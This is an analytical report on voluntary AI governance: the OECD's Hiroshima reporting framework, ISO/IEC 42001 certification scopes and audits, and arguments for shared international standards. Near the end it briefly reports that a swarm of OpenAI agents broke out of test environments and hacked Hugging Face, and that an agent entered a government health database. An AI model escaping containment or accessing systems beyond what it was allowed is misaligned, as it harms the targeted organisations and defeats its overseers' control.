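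The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks*, published in September 2025, analyses the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies with highly capable models reported thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole. Companies selling to consumers published documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses mostly disclosed information through contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical methods such as watermarking.

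When it announced the analysis, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The analysis could not establish whether this was true, because it relied on companies' unverified descriptions of themselves. It is better evidence of what companies think a responsible developer should report.

#### Interviews with the people who wrote them

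Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, looked at how companies had produced their reports. The researchers, from universities in Tokyo and Osaka, approached all 19 organisations that had reported by the end of April 2025 and interviewed staff from 11: seven Japanese companies, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers themselves. The researchers did not manage to interview the other eight organisations, which included Anthropic.

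Some interviewees had written for international bodies, others for national regulators, business customers, the general public or their own colleagues. Many found some questions hard to interpret. They didn't know whether to describe a particular model or company-wide policy, and those whose companies both build and use AI were unsure which role to write about. Some had mainly rearranged information that was already public, while others had to collect new information. Several Japanese companies had trouble coordinating the departments involved.

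Many interviewees also said the reporting work had been useful internally because it made departments share information and agree on who was responsible for what. This is the study's best evidence that reporting can change something inside a company, but it comes from people who had a reason to see their own work as worthwhile. None of the interviewees came from a company that had decided not to report.

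#### The objection to ranking

In June 2025 Ema and colleagues held a meeting at the University of Tokyo with most of their interviewees, as well as officials and academics. They presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The researchers came to agree that simple rankings were a bad idea. They argued that companies would try to raise their scores instead of being more open, and that the reports should earn companies credit for being transparent at all. The OECD's summary of its own analysis records the same objection from participants, who feared that a ranking would penalise honesty.

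The fear is reasonable, because as long as nobody verifies the answers, a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it, and a ranking would mostly reward good writing. But the people objecting included staff of the companies that the researchers proposed to rank. On the other hand, Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little by reporting if readers can't tell strong practices from weak ones. They add that companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose gaps. A useful ranking would first need some independent checking, which the scheme lacks.

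#### The Brookings study

Bogen and colleagues published their study through the Brookings Institution in January 2026, in partnership with the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil society representatives, and staff at major companies. They recruited the survey's 110 respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists, and Slack channels, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already follow AI governance. Even so, about half knew of the framework but did not know it in detail.

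The reports were hard to compare. Thirteen companies described practices across the whole organisation, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. About a third of the reports linked extensively to outside pages, sometimes in place of an answer. Companies can change those pages later, so a reader may be unable to tell what a company reported in a given year.

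The reports were also hard to verify. Most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test results that would show how well the measures worked. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny, and with the most staff to answer in detail, may have given less detail and instead pointed readers to documents they had already published.

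They blame the questions as well as the companies for the general answers. A question in the form "Does your organization do X?" encourages a short yes and a general description. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm they had policies without explaining how they remove personal details from training data.

Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the questionnaire, fewer than half had filed a report. Task force members Meta and Mistral had not reported by the end of November 2026.

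Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed Hiroshima reports, donate to Brookings. Joshua Meltzer, who co-wrote the study, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it appeared. The study discloses these ties, and it criticizes large companies' reports, which a donor would be unlikely to want.

### Which complaints version 2.0 answers

The OECD launched version 2.0 four months after the Brookings study, though participants had asked for several of the same changes in 2025. The new version deals best with the complaints about comparison. Bogen and colleagues wanted questions suited to different kinds of organisation and a mix of structured and open answers, and the new questionnaire has both. Companies can also state their size, which should help readers find similar firms.

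The OECD also made some vague questions more specific. Bogen and colleagues had suggested that companies explain who makes decisions in high-risk situations, whether the board has oversight and at what stages of a project risks are reviewed. Version 2.0 has a question on who can authorise a release, what evidence they need and what safeguards must be in place. It also has a box for board oversight and a table where companies list their practices at each stage from planning to operation. Companies can still answer badly, but they will find it harder to respond with a general statement of values.

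Another request was for examples of good reporting. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has helped by publishing a guide for newcomers that draws common patterns and good practices from the version 1 reports.

The complaints about verification still mostly apply. Companies can tick a box for independent red-teaming, but they need not say who did it, when, or what the testers found. They can fill in the "metrics used" field by naming the measures they use, without giving any results. Only a few questions separate current practice from plans. Companies can still rely on links, and several questions ask for them. The questionnaire also doesn't tie each risk a company identifies to the measure meant to reduce it.

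#### Early results from version 2.0

The first reports under the new version show what tick-boxes can add. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a 23 November 2026 post by three staff members, introduces 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. A full analysis will cover reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

A second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* of 1 December, reports how these organisations handle AI agents. Twenty-six of the 31 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Sixteen describe how they include agents in risk management over a system's lifetime. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to cover the tools it can use, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to. One of these eight, an organisation with fewer than ten employees, checks what each AI tool could do without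 human action.

Counts like these were much harder to get from the essays of version 1, and they are more informative than general praise for transparency. For example, six organisations with agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks. The drop from twenty to eight also suggests that the free text is worth reading, because two organisations that report the same practice may mean very different things by it. But the counts are based on what organisations report about themselves, and all 31 volunteered. The counts therefore aren't evidence of how companies in general manage agents, or of whether these companies' controls work.

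### What a reporting company has promised

- To the public at large, it has committed to the Hiroshima code. It decides for itself which measures are "appropriate", and the code gives nobody the power to enforce the commitment.
- To the OECD, it has attested that its answers were accurate, to the best of its knowledge, on the day it submitted them.
- Also to the OECD, it has accepted that it must report again within 12 months and respond to requests for more information in the meantime.
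- It has not promised anyone that it will set a risk threshold, hold back a model, let an auditor in or obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.
- If it stops reporting, the OECD may take its name and logo off the HAIP Brand page. The scheme has no fines.
- If it acts against its own report, or knowingly reported something false, the OECD may do the same, provided that somebody finds out.

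## What ISO/IEC 42001 certification commits a firm to

ISO/IEC 42001 lists things a company "shall" do, and a company that wants a certificate has to satisfy an outside auditor that it does them. This makes the standard much stricter than the G7's Hiroshima code, which mostly lists things companies "should" do. But nearly all of the standard's requirements concern how a company runs its AI work, and the company still decides how much risk to accept.

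### The seven clauses

The requirements fill clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), and run to about a dozen pages.

| Clause | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role for its AI systems (developer, provider or user), whose expectations matter, and where the management system begins and ends |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources |
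| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess and treat risks, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Employ competent people and keep proper documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments planned under clause 6 |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and have management review the findings |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, remove their causes and keep improving the system |

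ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause titles as ISO's standards on quality and information security, so a company certified under one of those already has many of the processes it needs. The wording has to suit a bank or a hospital as well as an AI laboratory. Clause 4 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant to it, but doesn't mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. A developer has to add those subjects itself, through its risk assessment.

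### Why it matters that companies set their own risk criteria

Under clause 6, a company deals with risk in six steps:

1. It sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. It identifies risks that could help or hinder its own objectives for AI. (ISO and IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", so a pleasant surprise counts too.)
3. It estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and the likelihood where that applies.
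4. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.
5. It chooses controls, meaning measures that change or maintain a risk, and writes a treatment plan.
6. It gets designated managers to approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

The company also needs a process for AI system impact assessments, which deal only with effects on people and society. These assessments must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

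The outcome depends heavily on the risk criteria a firm sets at the start. Suppose two laboratories each find that a new model can reliably exploit flaws in common software. Under the first laboratory's criteria, this is unacceptable without strong safeguards, so it delays the release. The second laboratory's criteria allow some increase in cyberattacks, so its managers accept the remaining risk and release the model that week. Both could conform to ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor could object if the first laboratory ignored its own criteria, but would struggle to object merely because the second's were lax, since the standard contains no risk threshold to measure them against.

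The standard does limit the company's freedom. The company's policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including the law. Its risk assessments must be designed to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", which makes it harder to assess a model more leniently because a competitor has just launched one. Managers must approve the remaining risks, so the company should know who accepted each one. The company doesn't have to publish the policy, the assessments or the approvals.

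Two companion standards offer guidance, but a company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following either. ISO/IEC 23894 covers managing AI risk, including how an organisation might decide the amount and type of risk it is willing to keep. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, covers when to do impact assessments during a system's life, what effects to consider and what to write down.

### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

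A company checks its chosen controls for omissions by comparing them with Annex A of the standard, which lists 38 controls in nine groups. The groups cover AI policy, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and other affected people, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B adds 25 pages of advice on implementing the controls.

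A company may leave out a control if its risk assessment shows that the control is unnecessary, or if no outside rule requires it. It may also add its own controls, and it can exclude a control for one AI system but keep it for another. It records these choices and the reasons for them in its Statement of Applicability. Google states on its ISO/IEC 42001 page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

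Two certified companies can therefore apply quite different controls, and outsiders would need both companies' Statements of Applicability to see the difference. Under the standard, companies must make their controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

Even the outline of Annex A is hard to establish without buying the standard. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports that secondary sources agree that the annex has 38 controls but not on how many belong in each group. The study also examined a free table in which NIST, the US standards agency, links its AI risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001. None of the table's 281 references to the standard is to a control in Annex A. Tesseract Academy sells checks of suppliers' certification claims, so it benefits if customers find certificates confusing, but it has published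 its data and code for others to test.

### From application to renewal

The company first chooses a scope, the part of its work that the management system covers. The scope can be quite small. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, confirms that a single department can count as the "organisation", in which case "top management" means the people who run it.

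The auditor then works out how long the audit should take. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, which also sells certification, starts with the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle and adjusts for factors such as system complexity, sensitive uses and reliance on outside suppliers.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors review documents, the scope and the design of the controls to see whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the system works in practice. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, puts stage 1 at one or two days and stage 2 at one to three weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the firm that audited AWS, Anthropic and IBM, so he knows the process well but also has an interest in selling it. A few weeks is long enough to find out whether people follow a procedure, but hardly long enough to repeat a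 frontier developer's safety tests, which the standard does not require the auditor to do.

According to the AIQI Consortium, a new organisation that is not yet fully operational may be able to get a certificate if it can show that it has suitable policies and procedures in place.

#### Nonconformities

An auditor who finds that a company has not met a requirement records a nonconformity. The company must address it before getting the certificate, and must also deal with the cause so that the failure doesn't happen again. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM finished the whole process in under three months with no nonconformities.

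The requirements can include ones that the company wrote into its own documents, so certification could help enforce a safety framework. If a laboratory made its framework part of the certified management system and then skipped a test the framework called for, the auditor could record a nonconformity. It is not clear that any developer has included its framework in this way. Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a looser connection than having an auditor check whether Anthropic follows the policy.

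#### Surveillance, renewal and withdrawal

A certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditor returns for a shorter surveillance audit. Sigman says these audits concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. A company that wants to renew then goes through a full audit. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that AWS passed that audit in November 2025 without any findings.

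Auditors are careful about how much they promise. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google Cloud's quality management was issued under a different standard, ISO 9001, but its caveats apply equally to ISO/IEC 42001. EY CertifyPoint warns customers not to treat the certificate as a guarantee of how well the company performs, because audits rely on samples. It also forbids Google from using the certificate as a label on products.

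If a company stops meeting the standard, the auditor can suspend or withdraw its certificate, but there is no fine. Losing the certificate could still be expensive if a customer requires it, and Sigman reports that Microsoft does so for some suppliers whose use of AI is high-risk. The legal benefits are more limited. CEN, a European standards organisation, approved the ISO/IEC text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but companies that meet it are not thereby presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act.

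### Accreditation and the late rules for auditors

Before an auditor can issue accredited certificates, an accreditation body reviews the auditor's methods and its staff's competence, and watches it carry out an audit. Sigman notes that the accreditation body repeats the process every year.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and companies could buy certificates at once. Accreditation bodies had no international standard written for auditors of AI management systems until ISO/IEC 42006 came out on 7 July 2025, about nineteen months later. Before then, as Tesseract Academy explains, they used older and more general requirements. ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what those auditors must demonstrate, and covers matters such as their knowledge of AI and how long an audit should take.

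Sigman recalls an organisation claiming to hold the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the standard's final draft was out. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for the standard to Schellman on 24 September 2024, so certificates issued before then could not have been issued under ANAB accreditation.

Several large developers got their certificates during the gap. AWS announced one in November 2024, Google Cloud in December (Manfra 2024) and Anthropic in January 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot followed in March 2025, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, an article on the Polish technology site CentrumXP.

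These early certificates have some value. AWS, Google and Anthropic all describe theirs as accredited, which means an accreditation body had checked the auditor. But that body used general rules that would suit a factory's quality system as well as an AI laboratory. On the usual three-year cycle, the first full re-audits of these companies are due from about the end of 2027, though their auditors may well have adopted the newer rules before then.

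Customers can also have trouble confirming an accreditation. BSI, the British standards body, announced in November 2025 that UKAS, the national accreditation body, had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. Nine months later, Tesseract Academy searched UKAS's public register, which lists 2,921 accredited organisations, and found no mention of the standard. The accreditation may be sound, but a customer would have to ask BSI for proof.

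### What each developer's certificate covers

Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified, and calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". She adds that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. The six companies have also submitted very different amounts of their work for audit.

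Some firms make it easier than others to see which products their certificate covers. OpenAI gives a broad description on its general *Security & privacy* page. Anthropic named no products when it announced its certificate, but it lists the standard on a help page about its commercial products and sends users of its consumer plans to a separate page. Microsoft certifies its services product by product, and CentrumXP counted eight by 2026.

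| Company | What the certificate covers | What it leaves out, or what remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Four services at first: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | AWS's other AI services, unless it has since added them; how Amazon trains its own models |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Google does not mention the research that produces its models |
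| Microsoft | Eight products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Security Copilot and Microsoft Foundry | Products not on the list; how Microsoft trains its own models |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business products and models, with OpenAI as both "producer" and "provider" | The auditor's name; whether unreleased models used inside the company count |
| Anthropic | An AI management system, listed among the credentials for its commercial products | Whether it includes the consumer versions of Claude, or research |
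| IBM | Granite language models | IBM's other AI products and models |

OpenAI's description is the broadest. In ISO's vocabulary, AI producers include those who design, develop and test systems, so the scope seems to cover making the models as well as selling them. OpenAI's other pages don't help a customer confirm this. *Product compliance status* (2026), a table OpenAI updated in July, shows which audits cover which products but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards but not this one. The certificate may cover everything OpenAI describes, but a customer has to ask whether it covers a particular product.

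IBM's scope is narrow, but it includes the development of a model family, which many customers will care about. AWS and Microsoft mostly describe services through which people use models, including some from other companies. Microsoft (2025), for example, announced a certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models that includes the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. Mastermind, an American-accredited auditor, issued that certificate for how Microsoft manages its service, so it is not an audit of how OpenAI trained the models.

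A product can change a lot while it remains certified. Microsoft 365 Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's technology when it was certified in 2025, but by the 2026 audit it could also use Anthropic's Claude, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. A management-system standard is meant to allow this, because the auditor checks whether Microsoft has a sound way of handling such changes. But a customer who took the 2025 certificate as approval of the product would now be relying on it for a different set of models.

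A provider's certificate does not extend to the companies that buy its services. AWS tells customers in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that they are not automatically certified "by association". Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lets customers use Copilot's certificate as evidence, but they must hire their own assessor to examine how they use Copilot.

### An example: certifying the interface but not the research

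Suppose a laboratory called Larkfield sells access to its models through a commercial API. A separate research division trains the models, tests them for dangerous abilities and uses them internally for months before any customer can. Larkfield obtains a certificate for "the AI management system supporting the Larkfield API". Real companies use similar wording. The software company ServiceNow states that its certificate is "limited to" the management system supporting ServiceNow AI products.

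| Larkfield's activity | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| Setting rules for API customers and looking for misuse | The procedures, and a sample of records |
| Assessing how the API could affect users and other people | The assessment, and what Larkfield did about it |
| Deciding whether to offer a new model through the API | The decision, and the documents the API team received from research |
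| Collecting data and training models | Little or nothing |
| Testing new models for dangerous abilities | At most, the results that research passed on |
| Using unreleased models inside the company | Nothing |
| Protecting model weights on the research division's computers | Nothing |

Larkfield could also try to leave out the Annex A controls on collecting training data and designing models, arguing that the API team does neither. The team would then treat the research division much like an outside supplier, and the controls on suppliers would still apply. A strict auditor might reject this argument because many of the API's risks originate in training, but a more lenient one might accept it if Larkfield had written down a plausible reason.

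The scope also affects who has to answer the auditor's questions. If it covers only the API business, "top management" could mean the head of that business, and the person who decides whether to train a more dangerous model might never meet the auditor.

This scope may be fine for a bank that wants to build a customer-service tool on the API, because an auditor has examined the service the bank is buying and found a working system for managing its risks. However, people who have never bought anything from Larkfield may be harmed if someone steals the weights of an unreleased model, or if that model causes harm while employees are using it. The certificate provides no assurance about either risk.

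The certificate shows who the auditor was, when it expires and what its scope is. Even the bank can't learn from it what Larkfield's risk criteria are, which controls Larkfield left out or whether the auditor found any nonconformities. Larkfield could share more. Microsoft, for instance, makes the audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot available as well as the certificate.

Tesseract Academy advises customers to ask for three things: the certificate number, the names of the auditor and its accreditation body with the date of accreditation for this standard, and the Statement of Applicability or at least a list of excluded controls. The certificate number matters because the international database of certificates, IAF CertSearch, doesn't let people browse everything an auditor has issued. The bank would learn most from Larkfield's list of excluded controls. If the list included most of the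 controls on data and development, the bank would know that the auditor had not examined how Larkfield made the model.

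## The case for shared international standards

The argument that companies should rely on shared international standards is older than ISO/IEC 42001 and the Hiroshima code, and the limits of those two texts don't settle it. Peter Cihon set it out in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Cihon pointed out that international standards bodies already knew how to get experts from rival countries to agree, and that their voluntary standards spread widely. Their cybersecurity practices, for example, had reached nearly 160 countries. Customers write such standards into contracts and governments write them into laws, so they eventually become expensive for a firm to ignore.

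Cihon was also concerned that ISO's work on AI in 2019 was mostly about making the market run smoothly, and that the leading laboratories that worried about safety were largely missing from the committees. Cihon wanted those laboratories to take part.

The idea has since gained more powerful supporters, among them the heads of two companies that such standards would restrain.

### Companies as judges in their own case

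A company that decides whether its own safeguards are good enough has a stake in the answer. If OpenAI, for example, decides that a model isn't yet safe enough under its own framework, it has to hold back the launch. This can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith, because people who have spent a year building a model will tend to read an ambiguous test result generously.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that if AI is to be democratic, "the most important decisions cannot be made by ...". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the same meeting that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports British foreign secretary Ed Miliband's view that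 protecting the public could not be left to technology companies.

Two months later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, compared AI with older industries in a speech covered by Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because someone held the makers to account.

Executives rarely ask for outsiders to have a say over their products, so the statements from Altman and Amodei deserve some weight, though slightly less because a common rule would also bind their competitors. Shared standards reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it. Many of the experts who draft ISO standards work for the firms that will use them, and a company picks and pays its own auditor. Still, a company can put a lax clause in its own framework without outside approval, but to get one into an ISO standard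 it has to persuade other companies, consumer groups and two-thirds of the voting countries on the committee.

### Comparing one firm with another

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI models. One developer rates its model "medium" for cyber risk and the other rates its own "high". The hospital learns almost nothing from these ratings, because each developer defined its own risk levels and designed its own tests. The "high" model may have been given a harder test. A government deciding which model to examine first has the same problem.

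A shared standard should make every company answer the same questions. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's AI site, presents the Hiroshima reporting framework as a source of standardised information that governments, developers and businesses deploying AI can rely on. *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, published on the European Commission's Futurium platform, recommends that firms use the framework's public reports as a benchmark for their own policies.

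The Brookings study found that the first Hiroshima reports were hard to compare, and the tick-boxes in version 2.0 still can't show which firm carries out a given practice better. To make that comparison possible, companies would have to use the same tests and publish the results, which is why Guterres asked for common methods "to evaluate and verify risks" as well as common baselines.

### Why one firm's restraint may not be enough

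A simple example shows the competition argument. Two developers, Alder and Birch, each have a model that is ready to sell but needs six more months of work on its safeguards. Each can wait or release early. The market is worth 10 units of profit:

- If both release at the same time, early or late, they take 5 each.
- If only one releases early, it takes 8 and leaves 2 for the other.
- Every early release also risks an accident that would scare off customers and bring trouble for the whole industry. The expected cost is 2 to each firm, whichever of them caused it.

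| | Birch waits | Birch releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | Alder 5, Birch 5 | Alder 0, Birch 6 |
| **Alder releases early** | Alder 6, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

If Birch waits, Alder earns 6 by releasing early and 5 by waiting. If Birch releases early, Alder earns 1 by doing the same and nothing by waiting. So Alder releases early whatever it expects Birch to do, and Birch reasons the same way about Alder. Each earns 1, though each would have earned 5 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

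Alder can't solve this problem by writing itself a stricter safety framework. If only Alder keeps such a promise, it earns nothing and the public still faces Birch's risky model. That is better than facing two risky models, but Alder's shareholders may not tolerate the promise for long.

Now suppose both firms accept a common standard, and a firm that breaks it loses some contracts. In this example, any loss greater than 1 makes waiting the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. That penalty is fairly small, but without it the numbers in the table don't change, and neither do the firms' decisions. The competition argument therefore supports only shared standards with consequences, though people sometimes use it to defend standards that have none.

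Alder and Birch have a partial way out because they will probably face this choice again with their next models. If each would respond to a single early release by never waiting again, then waiting is more profitable for both, provided they value the next round's profits at least a fifth as much as this round's. Each firm must also be able to see whether the other waited and did the work, which is harder to arrange because rivals test and use their models in private. Shared tests and outside verification would help a lot with this. They would do much less about a firm that thinks its next model will give it a permanent lead, because that firm has no reason to care about later rounds.

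Altman doesn't accept that OpenAI is in this position. He told the Security Council that he did not believe the company was "locked in a race" that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. He could be right. If releasing early lowered a firm's payoff by more than 3 in the example, that firm would wait whatever its rival did, and a company with much reputation to lose may well expect a loss that large. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure its releases were safe.

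ABC News noted, however, that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their leaders first called on the industry to "pace the frontier". This doesn't show that either man was insincere, since the new models may have been safe. The releases are also roughly what one would expect if both firms wanted to slow down but neither wanted to go first.

### The cost of many rulebooks

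Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, made the business case for shared standards in a July 2026 post for the OECD, under the heading "Fragmentation is the real threat". She complains that governments are producing a patchwork of rules that define risk and transparency differently.

A shared standard reduces the number of rulebooks each developer has to check its practices against. If ten developers sell in six countries, each with its own rulebook, they have to make sixty comparisons in all. If the six governments accept one standard, each developer makes one comparison and each government makes one to see how the standard fits its own law, for a total of sixteen. Smaller companies have more to gain because a large company can afford the extra lawyers that separate rulebooks require.

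Goldman also points out how long the AI supply chain has become. A single AI agent that books a customer's flight may depend on model developers, cloud companies, data brokers and the firms that connect AI systems to other software. If each of them means something different by "high risk", the business at the end of the chain can't tell what the others have already checked. This seems a more serious problem than extra paperwork, because it makes the information itself unreliable.

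Salesforce sells software worldwide and would save money under a single set of rules, but a company can also complain of "fragmentation" when it simply dislikes a particular strict rule. The saving also depends on governments accepting the common text in place of their own rules, which the EU has not done with ISO/IEC 42001.

### Who gets a say

Companies answer to their owners, and a person in Nairobi or Lima who is harmed by an AI system has no vote in OpenAI's decisions. International standards bodies can at least claim that someone from that person's country had a chance to object. ISO, for example, gives each national member one vote, regardless of the size of its economy.

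ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, made the most of this in the Seoul Statement of 2 December 2025. They issued it at a summit in South Korea that expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries. According to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), the three bodies committed themselves to:

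- take social as well as technical questions into account when they write standards
- deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
- build a more inclusive community of people who develop and apply AI standards
- work with governments and companies to build up skills in AI.

Seizo Onoe, who directs the ITU's standards bureau, called standards "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by". This is an attractive answer to people who think standards only settle technical details such as plug sizes. But the Seoul Statement commits only the three bodies, not AI developers, and their promise to deepen their understanding is so general that it would be hard to break.

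#### Does the G7 speak for enough of the world?

The Hiroshima code has a weaker claim to legitimacy because only seven rich democracies and the EU wrote it. China, which has several of the world's leading AI developers, took no part, and neither did India or any country in Africa or Latin America.

Supporters of the Hiroshima process can point to the Friends Group, which had 66 members by March 2026. Those governments' choice to back the code carries some weight. But Japan launched the group six months after the G7 finished the text, so most members endorsed rules that others had written.

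The objection is serious for the Hiroshima code but has very little force against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO has 170 national members, IEC has nearly as many, and the ITU has 194 member states. China's national standards body votes on the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, which held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018.

ISO is a non-governmental organisation, and some of its members, including America's ANSI, are private bodies, so describing its members as delegations of states is a stretch. A poor country has the same vote as Germany but may not have an expert to spare for years of drafting meetings, and the people who attend those meetings shape the text long before anyone votes on it.

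### How trade law favours international standards

Governments also have a legal reason to use international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that makes a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly finished. It can depart from the standard if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting people's health. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation serves such an aim and follows the international standard, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that disagrees has to prove its case.

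The best-known dispute under this rule was over the name "sardines", which the EU reserved for one species. Peru, which tins a related species, pointed to a voluntary international food standard that allowed sellers to use the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body sided with Peru in 2002, which led the EU to amend its regulation the following year.

The Hiroshima code almost certainly wouldn't count as an international standard under WTO rules. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to at least every WTO member. The G7 plainly isn't, though ISO and IEC have a good chance of passing that test.

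The rule has some large gaps for AI. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to a robot or a medical scanner, but a model that customers reach over the internet may count as a service, and the WTO's rules on services are looser about standards. A government could also argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is an inappropriate basis for a product rule because it deals with how an organisation runs itself. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a government that lost a case after that could stall the result by appealing.

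The rule can also work against safety. If ISO and IEC agree on a weak standard for testing AI products, a country that wants stricter tests may have to defend them against a trade complaint. People who rely on this argument therefore need to care about what the standard contains.

### What Altman and Amodei asked for

The Security Council meeting of 23 September was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France convened the meeting as Council president. It followed a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health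 statistics.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the two chief executives' requests.

| Subject | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control |
| Incidents | Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying them | A system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security |
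| Sharing threats | Secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts | No separate request reported |
| Verification | No separate request reported | Systems that let states assess frontier models and check that others keep their commitments |
| Prohibitions | No separate request reported | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |

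Altman also said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Amodei went further and wanted governments to be able to check compliance.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly calling for global standards that nobody has finished writing. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the Hiroshima code would give them much of what they want, since neither contains a test of what a model can do. Their speeches therefore do not count as support for the texts that companies can cite today.

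The speakers agreed most about incidents. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to be required to share the full record of what an agent did. Delangue was warier of the big laboratories, and warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies and everyone else. That worry is fair for standards in general, because the largest firms can send the most people to help write them.

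#### Britain's route and the American refusal

Britain wants to use the G20, whose members include China, India, Brazil and South Africa as well as the G7 countries. Britain will chair the group in 2027, and Miliband told the Council that AI would be at the centre of its presidency. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes to negotiate a global agreement that leaders can ratify at a summit in Manchester.

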